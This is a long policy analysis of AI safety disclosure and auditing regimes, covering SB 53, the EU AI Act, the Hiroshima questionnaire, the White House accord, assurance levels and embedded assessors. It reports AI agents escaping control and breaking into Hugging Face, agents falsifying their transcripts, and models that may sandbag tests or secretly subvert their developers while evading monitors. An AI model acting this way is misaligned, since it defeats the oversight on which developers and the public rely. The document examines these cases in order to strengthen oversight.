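Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is a useful test of these requirements because Google published it after the law took effect, and the model is very probably large enough to be covered. The table compares the report with the law's safety items and deadline.

| SB 53 requires | What Google published | What would probably also comply |
|---|---|---|
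| Publication by the day of deployment | The 217-page report accompanied a post 13 days after the first partners got the model | A short model card on the first day |
| A summary of risk assessments | Long accounts of the main risks | A few paragraphs |
| A summary of the results | Many scores, some of them hard to interpret | A statement that the model stayed below each threshold |
| The extent of third-party involvement | Separate sections on outside testing for several of the main risks | One sentence saying that nobody outside took part |

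Google went far beyond the minimum on the three safety items. Whether it published on time depends on what the trusted cybersecurity partners were doing with Argon from 30 September. Google needed to publish at least a short card that day if they were using Argon to protect their own systems, but not if they were mainly evaluating it, because Google hadn't then deployed it in the legal sense.

SB 53 doesn't obviously cover thezvi's complaints about the report's unclear scores and shifting comparisons. The law requires only a summary of the results. A company doesn't have to use the same baseline from one model to the next or say what score would have stopped the release, so even the much briefer card for Gemini 3.1 Pro may be enough.

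### False statements, secret reports and whistleblowers

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Neither rule applies to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time.

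The ban might not cover Anthropic's miscounted staff survey on Opus 4.6. A court might not consider the error material, since it didn't change METR's conclusion, and Anthropic could argue that it made an honest mistake. The ban is more useful against a company that falsely claims to have run a test.

The state also receives information that the public doesn't. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These reports to the Office are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the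 Office must produce an annual report on incidents that contains only anonymised and aggregated information.

It isn't clear that the break-in at Hugging Face had to be reported. It injured nobody, but the definition of a critical safety incident also includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and METR found that some agents had falsified their transcripts. However, the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so lawyers could argue either way. Incident reports are confidential, so the public has no right to see whether OpenAI filed one.

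SB 53 also protects some employees who report problems. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report.

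These whistleblower rules matter because an employee may be the only person who knows that a published claim is false. But they cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed a problem in another team's test wouldn't get the new protections, although California's general whistleblower law would still apply. The rules also don't protect an employee who goes to a journalist or to METR.

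Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which apply to large developers and go up to $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company subject to them earns about $1.4 million a day, more than the maximum fine for a single violation. For OpenAI or Google, bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit are probably stronger deterrents.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act imposes fewer duties to publish but gives regulators much stronger powers to inspect. Its rules on general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026.

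Article 53 requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, based on a template from the Commission's AI Office. They must also have a copyright policy and give companies that build on the model the information they need. They have to give the AI Office technical documentation only if it asks for it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

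Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act doesn't require the provider to publish the test results.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out the details of the EU's rules, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which leaves a lot to the company's judgement. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies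 that can't find a qualified evaluator. California only requires a company to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators.

Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can require access to the model through the provider's programming interface, or to its source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can then order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

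Unlike METR, the AI Office doesn't need a company's invitation. But it must follow confidentiality rules, so readers may learn little about what it finds. The table shows how both systems divide information between the public and the regulator.

| Information | Public | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Full text, apart from redactions | The same, unless it investigates |
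| California: risk tests on a new model | A summary | The same, unless it investigates |
| California: risk from internal use | Nothing | Regular summaries |
| California: critical safety incidents | Anonymised information, from 2027 | A report within 15 days |
| EU: safety framework and model report | A summary, if necessary for dealing with systemic risk | Full versions from signatories of the code |
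| EU: training content | A summary | Further documentation on request |
| EU: the model itself | Only what the provider offers users | Access for testing, including source code |

A company will report an incident more fully if its competitors can't read the report, but confidentiality also means that the public has to trust the regulator to look carefully. California could reduce that problem with little effort by publishing how many reports it received from each company, although the law currently calls for anonymised information.

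### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7's reporting framework grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started during its 2023 presidency of the group. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has run the framework since February 2025. Companies describe how they follow a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI, and the OECD publishes their answers. The first round produced 25 reports.

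Google (2025) submitted 28 pages of answers in April 2025. Most of them describe processes or link to other Google documents, including the progress report it had published two months earlier. When asked whether it used quantitative or qualitative measures of risk, and with what caveats, Google replied that it evaluated its models against "benchmarks for safety, privacy, and security" and listed some of the risks it tested for. It gave no results or caveats. When asked whether it used incident reports to help identify risks, it answered "Yes" and added some detail in a later comment.

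Google's answers to the questionnaire included some useful information. Google wrote that outside groups had designed their own tests of Gemini 1.5, some working full-time and others one or two days a week. It also named the committee whose decisions "inform releases" at Google DeepMind. Because companies answer the same questions, a customer could compare two companies' answers more easily than their annual reports. But none of the questions required a failure rate, and Google didn't give one.

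According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check whether the organisation is eligible, whether it answered every question and whether the links work, but not whether the answers are true. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD can request non-public information and can remove an organisation from its list if the answers turn out to be inaccurate. Since it doesn't look for inaccuracies, it would presumably have to learn of them from somebody else.

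Version 2.0 of the framework came out on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) wanted to attract more small and medium-sized companies and to extend the framework beyond the developers of large models. In its launch announcement, the OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new version. They range from Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI to a preparatory school.

The new form, OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, replaces many of the open questions with boxes to tick. This makes answers quicker to write and easier to count, and it stops companies from filling a page without answering. Some of the remaining open questions are better. One is about who has the authority to deploy a model or system and what evidence they need. Google's 2026 report leaves this unclear for its applications. Others are about the thresholds at which severe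 risks become unreasonable, and the risks from AI agents.

Readers can learn very little from a tick about how well a safeguard works, though. One box is for "network isolation from external access" during testing. OpenAI could have ticked it in good faith in May 2026 because it intended to isolate its agents, but some of them were reaching the internet by the end of that month.

Here is how the three systems do on the four questions.

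| Question | SB 53 | EU rules | Hiroshima questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must claims be precise enough to be false? | No, though materially false ones are illegal | Partly: the AI Office can demand more detail | No |
| Must the evidence be public? | Only in summary | Only in summary, and not always | No |
| Can an outsider repeat the tests? | Not from a summary | The AI Office can run its own | No |
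| Must an independent party with inside access confirm the claims? | No | Partly: the code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | No |

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state brought the case under two laws older than SB 53. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes both claims without mentioning SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

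OpenAI's public statements are an important part of the case. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive. The rest of the case concerns the company's conduct. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as saying the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment.

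The older laws have some advantages for the state, which doesn't have to show that anyone risked 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and can ask the court to change how OpenAI works and take away profits from the alleged misconduct. But the fines could be small. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, OpenAI's two named entities would together pay about $400,000. It might count violations very differently, for example by the number of misleading statements.

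According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Company-wide reports leave out this kind of number, but the state was able to get it from OpenAI, and it became public through a lawsuit.

Legal powers don't guarantee quick access, however. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information at the end of September. By mid-November, according to the complaint quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI had handed over "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.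 METR, which has no legal powers, had received about 1,200 transcripts within three weeks, but a company has much less to lose when it is cooperating with friendly researchers than when it expects a lawsuit.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and published detailed technical and independent reports. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That last point has some merit, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all had models break into real systems during tests, but it does little to defend OpenAI's own statements. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

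### Objections to mandatory reports

One objection to these laws is that they will mostly produce text that lawyers write to satisfy a list. Google's answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire suggest that this is a danger even when reporting is voluntary. The ban on false statements could make reports vaguer, because a company is much harder to sue for calling a risk "low" than for reporting an incorrect failure rate of 2 percent. I think the best solution is to require specific numbers, such as the rate at which attacks succeed against a model's safeguards, along with the method used to measure them. SB 53 requires a summary of results, which is a start, but it lets the company decide how much detail to include.

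The cost objection has already shaped California's law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance* reports that he worried about burdening the state's leading AI companies. The legislature then limited the main duties in SB 53 to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Most of those companies already published safety frameworks and system cards, so SB 53 probably adds little cost for them. The EU's lower threshold may cover some companies for which the cost is more serious.

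Conflicting rules are a bigger problem. EU law presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, but California law doesn't count it as a frontier model. The two systems also define incidents differently and set different deadlines. The EU's code gives companies five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, while California gives them 15 days to report incidents that meet its narrower definition. Mondaq adds that SB 53 diverges sharply from the Trump administration's preference for minimal regulation.

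SB 53 deals with part of this. It overrides new local rules on the same subject, and the Office of Emergency Services can let companies report incidents under an equivalent or stricter federal standard instead. It can't do much about EU requirements, but a company can use one set of test results for both California and the EU, and keeping two sets of deadlines is routine for any international business.

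After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another company's security and compromising its confidential information. That would cover what happened at Hugging Face much more clearly than the current definition does.

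## External auditors: the White House accord and the dispute over who controls the findings

A company can comply with California's law by stating that it used no outside evaluators. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that each would have an outsider check its safety controls. This promise goes further than the law, but nobody can enforce it.

### The accord and its deadlines

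President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia; OpenAI's president; and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

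The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers of checks that the companies agreed to:

- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
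- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is among those facing an audit, pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted the text.

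Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, and neither did the executives from the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir. Even this voluntary promise therefore doesn't cover Microsoft's claims about Copilot Cowork and MAI-Image-2.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met Trump's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

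| Step | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The accord sets no deadline for completing the audits. It also doesn't specify who may act as an auditor, what the auditor may see, who pays, or whether the results will be public.

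The order of the deadlines is also a problem. An auditor needs a stated standard to judge against, but each company can choose its auditor a month before its standards are due, and it can set those standards as low as it likes. The board committee may then meet only a month after the auditor arrives, so it could easily review compliance without any audit findings.

The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September it was to assess whether controls work. In the December statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), it is to "monitor model safety", which suggests watching continuously for problems rather than testing controls periodically. The difference may just be loose wording, but a company could choose whichever reading is cheaper.

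### Why publishing more would not be enough

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for what such auditors should do, came out eight months before the accord. It proposes that outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify companies' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards.

They hold that transparency alone is not enough because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential. Published details often omit the exact test conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result, and interpreting what is published takes expertise. Companies also have a commercial interest in finding their own products safe, and letting firms check their own work has gone badly in other industries.

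Brundage and colleagues expect these problems to grow. A company may use its most dangerous system only internally, where no outsider can test it, and a capable model may deliberately do badly on a test.

This is a good argument that publication isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that companies already publish enough. Microsoft could release its image model's failure rate now, without an auditor. The case for auditing is stronger for errors that no reader could find, such as Anthropic's counting an employee's missing answer as a no.

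An auditor can also assess a model correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. An auditor might examine the best-known product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, so even a perfect audit of ChatGPT would have missed them. A company might also change a filter or add a tool after the audit, combine safe components into an unsafe system, or protect its product well while leaving the model's weights easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

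### Four levels of assurance

Because audits vary so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Access | Scope | Confidence it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | One system and the decisions about it | No glaring problems, if the company's statements are true |
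| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to models' internals; samples of training logs; safety arguments; records of decisions and incidents; staff interviews | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Would catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not problems in unsampled areas or skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, any process or decision, and internal messages about safety | The whole company | Would catch most concealment |
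| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The whole company, including its hardware | Would catch deliberate deception, except by completely new methods |

Suppose a company claims that its monitoring software checks everything its internal AI agents do. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the policy and asks the staff responsible whether they follow it. At AAL-2, the auditor might pick a few thousand agent actions at random and look for the monitor's record of each one. At AAL-3, the auditor observes the monitoring for years and can look anywhere in the company for agents the software misses. At AAL-4, the auditor also checks what all the company's computing power is used for, in case the company is hiding agents.

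Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for every company near the frontier and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They think AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and funders invest heavily.

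Some of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would probably get more work if others adopted the proposal. That is a reason for caution about the recommendations, but it doesn't make the scale less useful. The accord doesn't specify a level, so a company could plausibly keep its promise with three weeks of AAL-1 testing.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

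A company might instead point to an existing certificate, such as one of Microsoft's certificates for nine AI systems under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. This type of certificate covers how the company manages AI, not whether any particular model is safe.

A certifier might check that a company has a procedure for maintaining its filters and that staff keep records of following it, while an auditor under the accord should find out whether the filters are running. Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons weren't running on contractors' chats for about eleven months. An auditor who compared a sample of those chats with the filters' logs would have had a good chance of noticing.

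One advantage of the ISO certificate over the accord is that its standard exists before the auditor arrives and the company can't rewrite it. The best arrangement would combine a fixed outside standard with tests of whether the safeguards work. The accord doesn't clearly stop a company from naming its ISO certifier as its external auditor, though doing so would do little to serve the accord's purpose.

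### Where current practice falls

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing assessments at AAL-1. The outside work described in OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* fits that level. It consists of independent tests in areas such as biosecurity, reviews of the company's testing methods, and trials in which specialists use the model on tasks from their own fields.

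Some work has since gone deeper. METR's 11-week project at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in length and access to data, though it addressed only one question. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors". thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements in detail.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice (six people, four months) | OpenAI selects the staff that Apollo may speak to |
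| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests (six weeks) | It can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. That is well beyond AAL-1, but an AAL-2 auditor would also read the records of release decisions and interview staff across safety, security, policy and product. thezvi observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. So the agreements reach roughly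 AAL-2 for the models and AAL-1 for the company. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up for about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would see how test results affect release decisions. This would help bring access to the company closer to AAL-2.

OpenAI says the four assessments support its commitments under the accord, but the assessors don't get the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators on 12 September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list.

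OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This is reasonable for a pilot, but an approved list of employees weakens the assessment even if everyone on it is honest, because outsiders often learn what to look for by talking to people management didn't choose.

### Who pays, who chooses and who approves the report

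Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and pays it directly for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting aren't settled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

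Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone doesn't disqualify an evaluator. But financial auditors work to common standards, and in the United States an oversight board can punish bad ones. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, they would require funding from someone other than the audited company. Until such safeguards exist, an evaluator's other business with the company matters more than the fee. An evaluator that loses one assignment can look for another, but Accenture could also put a much larger partnership at risk.

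A similar worry applies to Goodfire. thezvi mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but thezvi thinks Goodfire's project looks more like contract work for OpenAI than an outside check.

The companies still choose their assessors, and in many cases they also have a say in which individuals do the work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the magazine's objection is sound. A company could use this power to keep out a persistent critic, though it may also need it to reject someone who is about to join a competitor.

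Control over publication has caused the sharpest dispute. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Anthropic had apparently softened its position by 8 October.

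| Party | Position on publication |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, for evaluators it has worked with | They control their methods, conclusions and what they publish |
| Anthropic, for new evaluators | It may comment on reports and must approve them |
| OpenAI | No right to approve the full text, but it redacts confidential information |
| The evaluators' open letter | Evaluators should control their findings |

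Anthropic said it was inaccurate to describe all of its discussions as seeking significant control. But under its distinction between old and new evaluators, Anthropic will have the most control over Faculty's report if Faculty counts as new, even though Anthropic pays Faculty and Faculty's owner is its business partner.

More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, have signed the open letter. They also call for broad access and protection from retaliation. The companies mainly worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that one idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. That might protect secrets, but few employees would criticise their employer to an evaluator with a colleague in the room.

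Control over findings is hard to settle when the same information is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are a fair starting point. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

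Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo can publish that if the logs show it. If there are no logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, readers would learn only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. That is much better than telling readers nothing, but having a neutral arbiter would be better still. Brundage and colleagues suggest independent mediation for disputes about access, and companies could also use it for disputes about redactions.

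Even a perfect contract wouldn't remove all of a company's influence. METR has acknowledged that wanting developers to keep inviting investigators affected how it edited its report on Hugging Face, even though it had no funding from OpenAI.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

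Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it provided no details or written explanation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

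OpenAI fired Wang, by contrast, over access to an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She says she had needed the access for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once. It describes a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter covers in its 9 October statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company denies that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, says it agrees with the letter about keeping models possible to monitor, and declines to argue the details in public. METR declined to comment.

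The two accounts are closer than they look. OpenAI told reporters that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that some of it concerned that work. Korbak's account is consistent with this. OpenAI and Korbak disagree about whether the contact with METR broke a rule and whether the rule was the real reason. Outsiders can't settle either question without the investigation file, and OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to publish personnel records.

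The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that, according to Balesni, former colleagues are afraid to speak to him and to outside groups. Engineers can't be sure of avoiding Korbak's mistake if they don't know what it was. Since California's whistleblower rules don't protect someone who goes to METR, the simplest remedy would be for OpenAI to publish its rules on what employees may tell an embedded assessor and promise not to punish anyone who follows them.

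### Cotra's objection: find the evidence first

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity four days before the accord, raised a different objection. Even a well-paid and fully independent auditor needs a claim to check, and she thinks the companies' claims aren't ready. Cotra is concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and her argument has five steps:

1. The science of this risk is young. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and a good benchmark score may mean only that training taught the model to game the benchmark.
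2. Companies' claims about the risk are too general for anyone to confirm or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.
3. Before the industry can agree on standards, it needs a shared understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works.
4. Outside investigators should therefore concentrate on producing evidence. They should form hypotheses about the risk and test them in many ways, as scientists do.
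5. They should publish as much of this evidence as possible, so that other experts can reach their own conclusions.

Publication would also let competitors learn from each other, which they find hard to do in private for legal and social reasons. It would bring in scientists who gain little from faster AI development. It would also help readers tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

Other researchers support the first step. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it's very difficult to make sure that results apply much beyond a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford, who co-wrote the auditing proposal, says evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex. The second step applies to Anthropic's claim that severe misalignment is "very unlikely", which an auditor can't verify until Anthropic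 puts a number on it.

The objection is much weaker for risks other than loss of control. An auditor can already check whether a filter runs on all traffic, whether the model testers examined is the one customers use, and whether the company got the required approval before a release. The accord mainly covers controls of this kind. Cotra doesn't deny this, and calls verification a valuable role for outsiders to aim for.

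The auditing proposal also includes some of what she wants. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's, so an auditor could investigate an open question without waiting for the company to make a precise claim about it. They also accept that audits need meaningful standards.

The main dispute is over who sees the evidence. Under the auditing proposal, the board and sometimes a regulator would read the full report, while the public might get only a summary. That works for a company's accounts because accountants broadly agree on how to count revenue, so two competent auditors should reach similar answers. Experts have no such agreement on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR said that another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the evidence it saw at Anthropic. Cotra is therefore right that, for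 this risk, readers need the evidence as well as the auditor's conclusion.

Her standard is hard to meet, however, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence showed. And some evidence, such as how to get past the filters on biological weapons, shouldn't be public at all, so a confidential audit is clearly better in those cases.

The two approaches are compatible if each is used for the claims it suits. The same team could check privately that the monitoring software was running and publish research on the kinds of misbehaviour it misses. If the research showed that the software misses one harmful action in five, a company could set a maximum miss rate, and an auditor could test the following year whether the software met it. The minimum standards that the six companies owe by 31 January will come before most such research, so it would be sensible to revise them as the evidence comes in.

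### OpenAI's safety cases as something to audit

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases and would review a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Safety cases are well suited to auditing, and at AAL-2 an auditor would verify most or all of one.

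The November agreements don't go that far. Transluce will receive some safety case documentation, but OpenAI describes the assessments as "complementing" its safety cases, which is different from verifying them. Apollo's project comes closest, because it will assess four claims that could form the core of a safety case.

| Claim that Apollo will assess | What would refute it | What would make it more precise |
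|---|---|---|
| Training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions | Training tasks that rewarded subversion | Which training runs it covers |
| Strong tests and red teaming don't provoke subversion | One successful provocation | How many attempts testers made, and with what methods |
| Models haven't attempted subversion during internal use | One genuine attempt | Which models and which months |
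| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Cases that the monitors missed | The share they have to catch |

These claims are far more specific than "the model is safe", and a single counterexample could refute two of them, but they still need the details in the last column. The dates matter for the third claim because OpenAI's agents gained extensive control over parts of the company's research systems on 19 July. A version of that claim covering every model and all of 2026 would be very hard to defend.

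Apollo can't read every session. If it examined 30,000 chosen at random and found no attempts at subversion, the true rate could still be about 1 in 10,000, even if Apollo would have recognised every attempt. That rate would mean about 1,000 attempts in 10 million sessions. Apollo should therefore report how many sessions it examined and how it chose them, which wouldn't reveal any of OpenAI's secrets.

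Apollo will publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations, so some of the evidence should become public, subject to OpenAI's redactions. Outsiders could repeat some of the tests on released models but not on internal ones. Apollo could confirm the claims from inside the company, but only where it has approved access.

### Six companies and very few auditors

The six signatories need auditors by 31 December, and few organisations can do the work. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

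The companies can afford an audit. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would take at most 0.5% of that annual spending. The difficulty, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC, is that evaluators need a viable business model, and their obvious customers are the companies they assess.

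People are scarcer. Apollo's project takes six people four months to examine one kind of risk at one company. Doing the same work at six companies at once would take 36 people, and that wouldn't cover biological weapons, cybersecurity or model theft. Specialists in these fields are not interchangeable, which is partly why METR didn't review Anthropic's claims about biological weapons.

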